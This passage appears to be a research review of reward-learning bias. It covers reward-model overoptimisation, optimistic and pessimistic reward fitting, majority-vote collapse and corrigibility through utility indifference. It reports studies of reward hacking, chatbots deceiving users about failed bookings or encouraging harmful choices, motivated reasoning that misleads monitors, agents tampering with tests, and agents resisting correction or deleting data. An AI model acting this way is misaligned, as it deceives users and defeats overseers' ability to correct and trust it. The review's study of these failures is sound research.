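*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems, sampling N answers to each and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On harder, non-mathematical reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model ranked a long, orderly but wrong answer to one problem first out of 1,000, and ranked a short, correct answer to another 976th. A small model can probably produce an orderly layout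 more easily than correct arithmetic, so the overrated answers here were also the easier ones to produce.

The pattern also appears when developers replace the learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the model's score on a separate, more trustworthy test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined while the training score rose to 72%.

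More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a reward model with 70 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its choices to train much smaller reward models, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. They also measured how far selection moved the output probabilities from those of the original model, a distance K known as the KL divergence. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

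√(the smaller of log M and K)

Developers therefore risk exploiting the reward model's errors if they let K grow faster than log M. If the formula held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

Their experiments clearly rule out a gain proportional to M or to √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is weaker, because a plain logarithm fits almost as well. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the choices. But the experiments treat the large model's scores as the truth, so they leave out mistakes that most people share.

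### Favouring high attainable value on purpose

A learner that keeps receiving feedback on its own choices has a different problem, which is that it may never correct an underestimate. Suppose the office assistant can lay out a weekly summary in two ways, and the user accepts the first 60% of the time and the second 80%. After a few unlucky attempts, the assistant estimates the second at 30%. It then always uses the first layout, so it learns that layout's acceptance rate precisely but never discovers that the second is better. If it had overestimated the second layout, it would have used it and corrected the estimate.

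*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the general argument to work from 1982. Suppose a learner repeatedly acts on the hypothesis that best fits its data. The hypothesis it settles on will correctly predict the results of the policy it follows, because the learner sees those results constantly. That policy is the best one according to the hypothesis, so the highest value attainable under the hypothesis equals what the policy really earns, which can't exceed the highest value truly attainable. Fitting by likelihood alone therefore leans towards hypotheses under which too little reward is available.

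Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, corrected this with a bias in the opposite direction. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) writes their rule as a sum. At time t, the learner picks the hypothesis θ with the largest value of

L(θ) + α(t) × V(θ)

where V(θ) is the attainable value if θ is true. The weight α(t) must grow without limit, so that the learner keeps trying options that might be better. It must also grow more slowly than t, so that the evidence eventually outweighs the bias.

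Kumar and Becker proved that the long-run average performance matches that of a controller that knew the truth from the start. Mete and colleagues proved that, with a suitable weight, regret over T steps grows only as fast as log T. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning with neural networks.

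This approach, called optimism, is designed to favour hypotheses that make reward easy to get. It is safe in these problems because the learner is uncertain about how the world works but sees the true reward of whatever it tries. A developer who applies optimism to reward functions needs another way to find out when a favoured one is wrong.

### Optimism and pessimism about reward functions

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, apply the rule to human choices. Their method, VPO for short, picks the reward function r with the largest value of

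L(r) + s × α × V(r)

Here s is +1 if people will judge new answers during training, and −1 if the developers have only a fixed set of old comparisons. The positive sign gives optimism and the negative sign gives pessimism. V(r) is the highest average score that any policy can get under r, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

V(r) = the maximum, over all policies π, of E[r | π] − β × (KL divergence of π from the original model)

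Suppose a developer is choosing between two reward functions, H and E. Under H, people want accurate answers, which are hard for the model to write. Under E, they want confident answers, which it can write easily. The attainable value is 2 under H and 5 under E. The recorded choices have a log-likelihood of −10 under H and −10.8 under E, so they are e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as probable under H.

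| Weight α | H with optimism | E with optimism | H with pessimism | E with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10.8 | −10 | −10.8 |
| 0.2 | −9.6 | −9.8 | −10.4 | −11.8 |
| 0.5 | −9 | −8.3 | −11 | −13.3 |

Optimism switches to E when −10.8 + 5α is greater than −10 + 2α, or when α exceeds 0.8/3 (about 0.27). The developer then trains the model to write confident answers, although the evidence favours accurate ones. Pessimism keeps H at every weight. If the two log-likelihoods were swapped, pessimism would switch from the better-fitting E to H above the same weight of about 0.27.

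With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the gap in log-likelihood would be 8, and optimism would need a weight of about 2.7 to change the result. The bias matters most when the choices are few or ambiguous.

### Why the scores must be centred first

Adding 100 to every score under E leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the log-likelihood stays at −10.8. But the attainable value rises from 5 to 105, so an optimism weight of just 0.01 now selects E. Worse, under optimism, adding larger and larger constants could raise any reward function's total without limit.

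Cen and colleagues therefore consider only reward functions whose average score is zero over a fixed distribution of answers, such as the original model's answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result by subtracting that average from V(r). In both cases, the corrected V(r) measures how much the answers could improve on the average.

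Centring fixes the zero point, and the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale, because a gap of 1 has to mean a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is picked. But that scale reflects how reliably people choose, which may differ from how much they care. Readers notice at once which of two answers sounds more confident, but they may struggle to tell which is more accurate. A difference in confidence can then produce a wider score gap than a difference in accuracy, even if readers care far more about accuracy. Qualities that are easy to see therefore get an extra advantage in attainable value.

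### What VPO guarantees and how it performed

Cen and colleagues rewrite the objective in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers never have to calculate V(r) directly. This works because, for a given r, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Both versions of their method fit the comparisons, but the optimistic one also pushes the model away from the answers used for centring, while the pessimistic one pulls it towards them.

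They prove that, with optimism, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as fast as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With pessimism and N old comparisons, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√N, provided those comparisons cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give. Both results assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward, so neither applies to people who consistently mistake confidence for accuracy.

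The bound for optimism also contains a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the rewards. If C is 2 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 26 billion. Chen and colleagues describe a refinement by Li and Yan that recentres the scores on the current model's answers in each round. This removes the exponential factor for a simple choice among fixed options, though regret then grows slightly faster with T.

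The experiments gave mixed support to optimism. In simulated problems with a suitable weight, VPO did slightly worse than plain fitting for the first 100 rounds and better later. Cen and colleagues also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters for three rounds, comparing VPO with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On one benchmark, VPO won 22.53% of comparisons after the first round, against 20.53% for the standard method, but after the third round the two were nearly level at 22.15% and 22.19%. On a second benchmark, VPO finished with 7.61 points out of 10, against 7.46.

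The evidence for pessimism was clearer. On a set of science questions with a fixed supply of comparisons, the standard method's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps, while pessimistic VPO kept its gains.

### When the model writes the next comparisons

In the optimistic version, the current model starts each round by writing two answers to a new prompt. A judge picks one, and the developers add that choice to all the earlier ones, refit the reward function and retrain the model. The model's current behaviour therefore determines which answers people compare next.

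Return to the developer who set α at 0.5 and trained on E, which leads H by 0.7. Suppose people now compare a confident but wrong answer with a plain and accurate one. E gives the confident answer a 90% chance of being picked, and H gives it 20%. If people can check the facts and pick it only 20% of the time, each comparison shifts the log-likelihoods towards H by

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.4

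On average, a single comparison is enough to rank H first again. The error caused by optimism has then been corrected, and the developer has learned something that the old comparisons didn't settle.

If people can't check the facts, they may pick the confident answer 90% of the time. Each comparison then shifts the log-likelihoods towards E by about 1.1, and the next round trains the model to sound even more confident. Because E now predicts people's choices very well, more comparisons of this kind will only strengthen it, even if everyone who picked the confident answer wanted an accurate one. A language model acting as the judge may make the same mistake. Cen and colleagues used such judges in their online experiments with language models.

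Correction also requires the two answers to differ. Once the model almost always writes confident answers, both answers in a typical pair will sound confident, and the judge's choice will be little evidence of whether people prefer confidence to accuracy. In Li and Yan's refinement, one answer comes from the current model and the other from the previous one, which helps while the two models still differ. Developers could also use one of the rules for choosing questions to look for informative pairs.

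The language model has no incentive to steer the reward model in this procedure, because each round trains it only to score well under the current reward function. The preference for high attainable value comes from the rule the developers use to fit the reward model. Training that added up rewards across rounds could create that incentive, as it did for the personal trainer who gained by changing Diana's mood.

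New human judgements can also reduce overoptimisation without an optimistic term, because people see the answers that the old reward model overrated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on new feedback slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

### Pessimism and the good answers it misses

If no new judgements will arrive, nobody will discover that an answer was overrated, so it makes sense to distrust high scores that rest on little evidence. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, do this by replacing the single score with a range of possible scores. Their pessimistic score for an answer is

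−β × ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where the average runs over the possible values of r. Suppose an unusual answer is equally likely to deserve a score of 2 or 6, and a familiar one certainly deserves 3. The average for the unusual answer is 4, but with β = 1 its pessimistic score is about 2.7, so the familiar answer wins. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the worst case.

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, they treat the answer as unusual and reduce its score. This penalty moved the wrong answer that had ranked first out of 1,000 down to 996th, and the correct one that had ranked 976th up to first. At N = 512, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school mathematics problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning tasks. Ignoring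 the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better on the harder tasks, at 22.1%.

Pessimism makes the model miss good but unusual answers. In the example with possible scores of 2 and 6, the developer loses 3 points whenever the unusual answer deserves 6, and never finds out. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for keeping the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original one, which held back better answers that were only slightly unfamiliar. Their own penalty is more selective, but it favours familiar answers, which suits mathematics problems with a required format better than it would suit a request for an original idea.

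Pessimism also doesn't help much with mistakes that most judges share. If thousands of people have picked confident answers over accurate ones, the training data contains many confident answers, so the reward model has little uncertainty about them and the penalty barely applies.

In VPO, pessimism also favours reward functions under which the usual answers are close to the best possible. Some methods for learning from behaviour would similarly conclude that Walter was content indoors. A developer with only old comparisons may accept this, since the original model's answers are known to be at least tolerable. But if those answers were mediocre, pessimism makes it harder to notice that people wanted something better.

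## Do trained language models show the bias?

None of the language models researchers have tested is an explicit value learner. These models don't assign probabilities to a list of candidate goals, and their training doesn't calculate attainable value. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. Researchers can therefore only look for behaviour that resembles the bias, in models that have some influence over the standard that decides their reward. Every such result also has a simpler explanation, that the reward was fixed all along and the model found the best way to earn it.

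### Learning from a majority vote

Developers usually train a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that match a known solution. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model without known solutions. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it agreed with the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The model therefore produced its own evidence about which answers were correct, much as the household robot set its own task by pulling a lever.

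At first this worked well. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the true solutions. At its best, it scored about twice as high on new competition problems as it had before training. But on the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model was then writing essentially random text, followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

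A model that gives the same answer to every problem wins every vote and earns full marks. A model that solved every problem correctly would too, but this model couldn't do that. The attainable value is therefore 1 if the votes settle on a single repeated answer, but only the share of problems the model can solve if they settle on the true solutions. Shafayat and colleagues expect collapse especially when giving a uniform answer is easier than learning the task, and their results fit this. The model collapsed sooner on the hard problems than on an easier set. Trained on only the easiest third of the hard set, it went through the data three times without collapsing.

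Another of their experiments tests whether the model's influence over the labels matters. They collected majority answers from the original model once and used them as fixed labels for training. Training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. The fixed labels also contained mistakes, but the model could no longer change them by changing its own answers. This is the best evidence from language models that removing a learner's influence over its standard can prevent it from drifting towards an easy one.

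However, the rule "agree with the majority" never changed during training, and giving the same answer every time is an optimal way to follow it. Shafayat and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers intended. That description is as accurate as saying that the model changed its goal.

### Easy answers and favourite answers

A more informative rival explanation is that majority voting favours whatever the model already tends to say, whether or not it is easy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) takes this view. Making the model's answers more random changes how fast it collapses onto its initial majority answer, but not whether it does. Rewarding variety can keep a correct answer among the samples, but it can't change a wrong majority if the reward treats all answers alike.

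Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a formula for the simplest case. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model gives the first with probability p, and three samples vote. The average push towards the first answer is then proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7, the push is 0.084 and the first answer becomes more common, whereas if p is 0.4, the push is −0.048 and that answer becomes rarer. The formula doesn't include correctness or difficulty, so the model's most common answer becomes more common whether it is right or wrong.

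But this doesn't explain why the answers to thousands of different problems should become the same. Ding's explanation is that the problems share parameters. Changing some of these, such as a general tendency to answer with a particular number, affects every problem at once, so they collect training signal from all N problems. A parameter that matters for only one problem gets 1/N of the signal. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own favourite answer, which gives the shared tendency more time to take over. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins when

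λ² × N × G ≈ 2.6

λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. For a model that initially gives its favourite answers 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. The threshold is then about 500 problems if λ is 0.1 and about 130 if λ is 0.2. These values of λ are only illustrations, but experiments that Ding cites found a threshold. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

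Ding also trained a small language model in this way. Removing the shared direction from its parameters prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse. The model therefore seems to settle on the uniform answer because it is easy to learn, as one change to the parameters works for every problem. This is a kind of bias towards what is easy, but it comes from how training works and doesn't require any comparison between goals. In the simplified model, a language model that starts confident enough never collapses, even though it could earn full reward by repeating one answer.

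Majority voting also works better than either account might suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used the same sampled answers to compare the parameter changes that majority votes would cause with those that true solutions would cause. In all five models they tested, the two changes pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error. A wrong vote does little harm to the model's answers on its own problem, because other problems in the batch cause more than 99% of the change in those answers. For one model, the majority was wrong on 76 problems in the first batch, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

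According to Wilson and colleagues, the effect of mistakes depends on whether they have something in common. Reversing up to 30% of the true labels at random didn't change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which picked the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. An answer that wins the vote on every problem is a shared error of this kind. Wilson and colleagues found no such error at the stages of training they examined, so the pull towards an easy answer probably isn't steady from the start, and may take over only once the errors begin to follow a common pattern.

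How often that happens depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the majority vote with 1,024 problems. Only models with extra mathematical training improved, though one general-purpose model improved on science questions for a while before collapsing towards a single output after 500 steps.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the true solutions with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. This lowered the training reward in most cases and made almost no difference for one model learning mathematics. Familiar mistakes were therefore no easier to learn than true solutions, which suggests that the uniform answer had an advantage because it was the same everywhere.

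### Users who are easy to please

A developer can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) with simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down came from other language models. They started with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well.

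In one setting, users came to the chatbot as if to a therapist and described a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users preferred sound advice. A minority, described in their profiles as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave better ratings if it encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

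Unlike the agent that had 101 possible informants and asked the only one who would say "death", this chatbot could not choose its users, and it gained nothing by preferring one kind to another. It got the most reward by telling each kind of user what that kind would reward, which is personalisation in pursuit of a fixed target, the thumbs-up. To test whether a model seeks out people who are easy to please, an experimenter would have to let it influence whose ratings count.

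Another of their settings comes closer to the bias. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tend to give poor ratings if the chatbot admits the error. During training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. If the user decides to stay at home, the chatbot can satisfy them without a working booking tool.

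Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to catch. This experiment comes closest to showing a model replacing a hard goal with an easier one by changing what a person wants, as the theory of influenceable preferences predicts. But the plainer explanation still fits, because the target was always a high rating, and dissuading the user was one way to get it.

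The evidence is also limited because no real people took part and the conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where influence should be more useful, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They found similar behaviour in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour isn't specific to one small model.

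A more recent project, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), adapts this set-up by improving a model's written instructions instead of its parameters. Its simulated users are either trusting or sceptical, and the expected strategy is to agree with every trusting user and refute sceptical users' ideas. If a strategy appears in the instructions, researchers may be able to tell from reading it whether the goal is good ratings in general or the users who give them most easily.

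### Reasoning towards a trained conclusion

A model can also make its task easier by interpreting its instructions in a convenient way. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) examined whether training can cause a model to reason like this. Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give a model with 8 billion parameters a fixed tendency. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned always to recommend an immediate reward over a larger delayed one, a safe option over a risky one, or the reverse of either. Howe and Carroll then gave each version principles that required the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason through them before answering.

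As training went on, all the versions followed the principles less and produced more motivated reasoning, meaning arguments for a conclusion already chosen. One version, told to look for the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate reward because "I may not even need it in a year". A larger model graded how genuine the reasoning was. One of the researchers also graded 50 examples, and the two grades differed by at most one point out of five on 46 of them.

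These arguments misled a small monitoring model. In a growing number of cases, it spotted a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake on at most two of about 60 examples.

The experiment shows that a trained model can produce reasoning that justifies ignoring its instructions, which is one of the abilities an agent with this bias would need. It doesn't show that the model prefers easy goals, because recommending the reward now takes no more work than recommending it later, and the model's reasoning shifted in whichever direction it was trained. A habit learned in training would explain the results just as well. Howe and Carroll also tested only one model and ran each experiment once. Their main prompt had the model give its own view of the correct answer before considering the principles. With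 a stricter prompt, the model complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still declined during training.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested more directly whether models favour convenient readings, by reversing the payoffs. In one task, a card earns 10 points if it is "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model holds a black, heart-shaped card with an H on it. If the rule means "(diamond and white) or H", the card earns 10. If it means "diamond and (white or H)", the card earns 90. Choi and colleagues paired each case with one that swapped the two scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that always read the rule the same way would average 50, and one that always chose the profitable reading would score 100.

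The stronger models scored above 50, though even the best was far from 100. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exploited the ambiguity most, worked out that it should get 10 points, then argued for the other reading because that reading gave it 90. In another task, a user asked for "some" of the items the model held, such as gold rings. One Llama model handed over a single item in 318 of 480 trials, although when Choi and colleagues asked, it correctly answered that the user wanted more than one.

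So these models, which are now well behind the best, could already choose between readings based on their payoff. But the prompt had told them to keep as many items as possible or to get the most points, so they didn't have to discover what their goal was.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with an ambiguous tax law, and its results are harder to interpret. When asked what the government would prefer, many of the models answered that it would like the taxpayer to pay less, and some argued that high rates can reduce revenue. This belief is convenient for an assistant whose job is to keep the bill down, but the argument about revenue is also a real one in economics. An experimenter could test whether the assistant's job or the economic argument explains the answers by putting the same question to a copy of the model that has no bill to reduce.

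### Asking or guessing

An agent with an unclear task can ask what the user meant, and a biased one would avoid asking when it expected an inconvenient answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) measures how often agents that operate a computer ask such questions. In its information tasks, simulated users often leave out some of their requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and each of the other models in 5% or less.

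Agents therefore guess most of the time, but the pattern doesn't look much like evasion. Of the 609 questions the agents asked across all tasks, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. The agents also asked more often on difficult tasks. On information tasks that an agent failed even when it had the full request, it asked 7.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% on the others. We might expect an agent that avoided bad news about its task to ask less often on difficult tasks, although this evidence compares different tasks, not two readings of the same task.

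The agents also had little reason to expect useful answers. In information tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases, whereas they met 61% of the same requirements when the original request included them. About 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task. An agent that seldom asks under these conditions may be choosing sensibly, or it may be poor at noticing what is missing.

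Evidence about coding agents has a similar gap. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions, describes agents as still brittle when a request is unclear, often wasting computation or failing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) collects tasks in which essential information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task requires agents to find the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The benchmark includes a task only if the reference models pass it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passes nearly 90% of the time once it has the answers. These checks make it a good test of whether agents know when to ask. But they also mean that guessing almost never succeeds, so an agent that fails to ask has no easy reading to gain from, and its failure to ask is evidence of poor judgement rather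 than bias.

### Tasks that nobody can complete as written

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the automatic tests for a coding task contradict its written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

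These agents may have chosen the reading of the task under which they could succeed, since they could make the tests pass but not while following the instructions. Another possible explanation is that they learned to pass tests because developers often use tests to decide the reward in training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a similar explanation, as a conjecture, for shortcuts on science questions. If only the final answer earns reward, guessing an answer and then checking it is always better than giving up, and training gives the model no reason to prefer a proper derivation. The paper suggests a controlled training experiment to test this.

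Newer models don't necessarily behave like GPT-5, and the wording of the task strongly affects what a model does. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents given an impossible task can choose among seven actions, including asking a human for help, refusing and stopping. Anthropic's Fable normally asked a human first and then stopped. When the prompt told it to stop if the tests were logically flawed, it tended to stop straight away. A cheating rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a general preference for easier goals.

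Anthropic treats this kind of reasoning as a risk. In its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act, it tells Claude to avoid motivated reasoning towards cheating, or towards conclusions that would let it finish some version of a task. It adds that Claude may simply report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified. The constitution describes the bias quite closely but gives no estimate of how often it happens.

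Difficulty itself seems to affect how often models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games with deliberately planted opportunities to cheat. In most models and games, cheating increased steadily as the game became harder, and telling the models to obey the rules reduced it without eliminating it. A preference for easy goals would produce this increase with difficulty, but so would the pursuit of a fixed reward, because cheating becomes relatively more attractive as honest play becomes less likely to win.

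### An experiment that would isolate the bias

A better experiment would keep the evidence about the user's wishes the same and vary only how hard each reading is to carry out. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the duplicate customers" in a database. The user may want to merge records that describe the same person, or just delete rows that are exact copies. Given the wording and the files, there is a 60% chance that the user wants merging. The agent has a tool for each job, but a random fault has disabled one of them. With a working tool, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. Without one, it must do the job by hand and succeeds 30% of the time.

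The fault has to be random, and the agent has to know this. If the user had supplied only a merging tool, the agent would be right to treat that as evidence that the user wanted merging. Swapping the fault between the tools also keeps the difficulty the same, since each version has one easy reading and one hard one, so agents' tendency to cheat or ask more often on harder tasks couldn't explain a difference between the versions.

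An unbiased agent that can't ask may also choose the easier job, as the relief driver did, so recording which job the agent does isn't enough to show bias. For example, if only the deleting tool works, merging has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance of giving the user what they want, and deleting has a 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% chance.

The experimenter should therefore also record the agent's stated probability for each reading and offer it a free question with a truthful answer. Asking raises the chance of success to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% in the first version and to 54% in the second. Different kinds of agent would then behave differently:

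| Agent | Only the merging tool works | Only the deleting tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, can ask | Asks | Asks |
| Unbiased, can't ask | Merges; gives merging 60% | Deletes; still gives merging 60% |
| Follows the likelier reading out of habit | Merges | Merges |
| Biased towards the easy goal, can ask | Merges without asking; reports that the user meant merging | Deletes without asking; reports that the user meant deleting |

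To get a baseline for the stated probabilities, the experimenter could give the request and the notice about the fault to a copy of the model that has no work to do. If the working agent's probabilities change with the fault and the idle copy's don't, the work has affected the interpretation. The experimenter could sort the agents' replies using the categories in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which separate agents that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. The third group matters because an agent that never saw a second reading can't have chosen between the two. By the usual statistical standards, about 390 different requests in each version would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often agents choose a given reading.

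This would show whether a model has the bias but not what caused it. To find the cause, the experimenter could train two copies of one model. The first would earn reward for doing what the user wanted, fixed before the model started work, so it would do best by asking. The second would earn reward from a grader that judged its work by whatever reading it reported. It could succeed 90% of the time by quietly adopting the easy reading, compared with 66% or 54% if it asked and followed the answer. If only the second copy's interpretations came to depend on which tool worked, the likely cause would be its influence over its own goal. If both copies' interpretations did, the more likely cause would be a general preference for easy work.

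Developers would learn from the comparison whether it is safe for a grader to judge a model's work against the model's own account of its task. A sceptic could still object that a fixed reward explains the second copy's choices equally well, as one can explain any learning process.

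## What remedies have been proposed, and what does each cost?

The first copy in that experiment has no reason to favour an easy reading, because somebody settled what the user wanted before it started work. Designers can't always settle this in advance, because they often find out what they want by watching an agent get it wrong, and then need to correct the agent. So several researchers have looked for ways to let an agent's goal change during use without giving the agent a reason to interfere with the change.

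### Compensating the agent for a new goal

Armstrong's essay *Proper value learning through indifference* starts with a bargain between two people. One gives £10 a day to a malaria charity, and the other wants that money to go to Oxfam. The donor thinks a pound does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If the other person gives £9 a day to the malaria charity, the donor can switch to Oxfam without losing anything by their own standards. Designers can offer an agent a similar deal, with reward as the compensation.

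In Armstrong's 2015 paper, the agent maximises a running total U. At first U is simply its current reward function, u. When an approved signal tells the agent to change from u to v, the total becomes

U = v − E[v | change] + E[u | no change]

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to get under the new function, and the third adds what it would have got if it had kept the old one. Armstrong sends the signal through a random device with a tiny chance of permanently blocking it, which gives "no change" a definite meaning.

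In the cake or death example, u is the even mixture of the two goals. An agent that kept this mixture would cause three deaths and score 1.5, so the third term is always 1.5:

| | Reward under the new function | Expected reward, subtracted | Compensation, added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer says "cake" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Programmer says "death" | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent doesn't ask | – | – | – | 1.5 |

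The agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding the question, even if it is sure the answer will be "cake", and has no reason to seek out the one informant in 101 who would say "death". It still has a reason to do its new job well, because the subtracted amount doesn't change after the switch. If it hears "cake" and then bakes nothing, its total is 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

The scale of the new function makes no difference either. If three deaths were worth 30 under the death function, the agent would get 30 − 30 plus its compensation. Armstrong's first version of the rule lacked this property, because it subtracted the old function's expected value after the change. If the new function had been the old one plus 10, an agent using that version would have sacrificed up to 10 points to cause the change.

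But the rule also removes the good reason for asking. An ordinary value learner that is evenly split, and can't foresee the answer, gains half a point by asking. The indifferent agent gains nothing, so even the smallest penalty for asking stops it from asking, and it then kills three people. Its programmers have to send the signal themselves or add a separate incentive to learn. The essay argues for a separate incentive that designers can adjust, since they can then see more easily what it does.

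### What an indifferent agent fails to protect

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of compensation in *Corrigibility*, for an agent with an off button. Pressing the button replaces the agent's normal reward function with one that rewards shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch between two functions as the most basic form of value learning from observation, so the results also matter for agents that learn a new goal.

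Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will. It therefore accepts any gain under its present function, however small, in return for any loss under the later one, however large. Suppose the office assistant is writing notes, which earn it 9, and knows that its user will switch it to reports tonight. Deleting the recordings of past meetings would speed up its work and raise the score for notes to 9.1, but reports written without the recordings are worth 0 instead of 5:

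keeping the recordings = 5 − 5 + 9 = 9

deleting them = 0 − 0 + 9.1 = 9.1

So it deletes the recordings. It would just as readily delete the program that receives the user's instructions if that also gained it a tenth of a point.

The agent may also build helpers that nobody can correct. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if that is even slightly inconvenient. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. That seems too generous, since Armstrong concedes that his agent might not maintain its means of updating its values and could create helpers that lack those means. He says that being willing to trade later value for a small present gain is a necessary, though perhaps undesirable, part of indifference.

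Ignoring a coming change in goals also leads to poor plans. Suppose an assistant can write a decent note now or a better one tomorrow, and knows that by tomorrow its goal will be to write reports instead. If it ignores that change when planning, it will wait for tomorrow and never write the note.

The compensation creates a further problem if it depends on what happens when nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation rises from 5 to 10 and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". They think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might prevent it, but they see no easy way to make the agent protect its off switch.

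The details of the compensation matter too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that compensates the agent only once it reaches a situation where someone can press the button. Such an agent may still have a reason to avoid those situations, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

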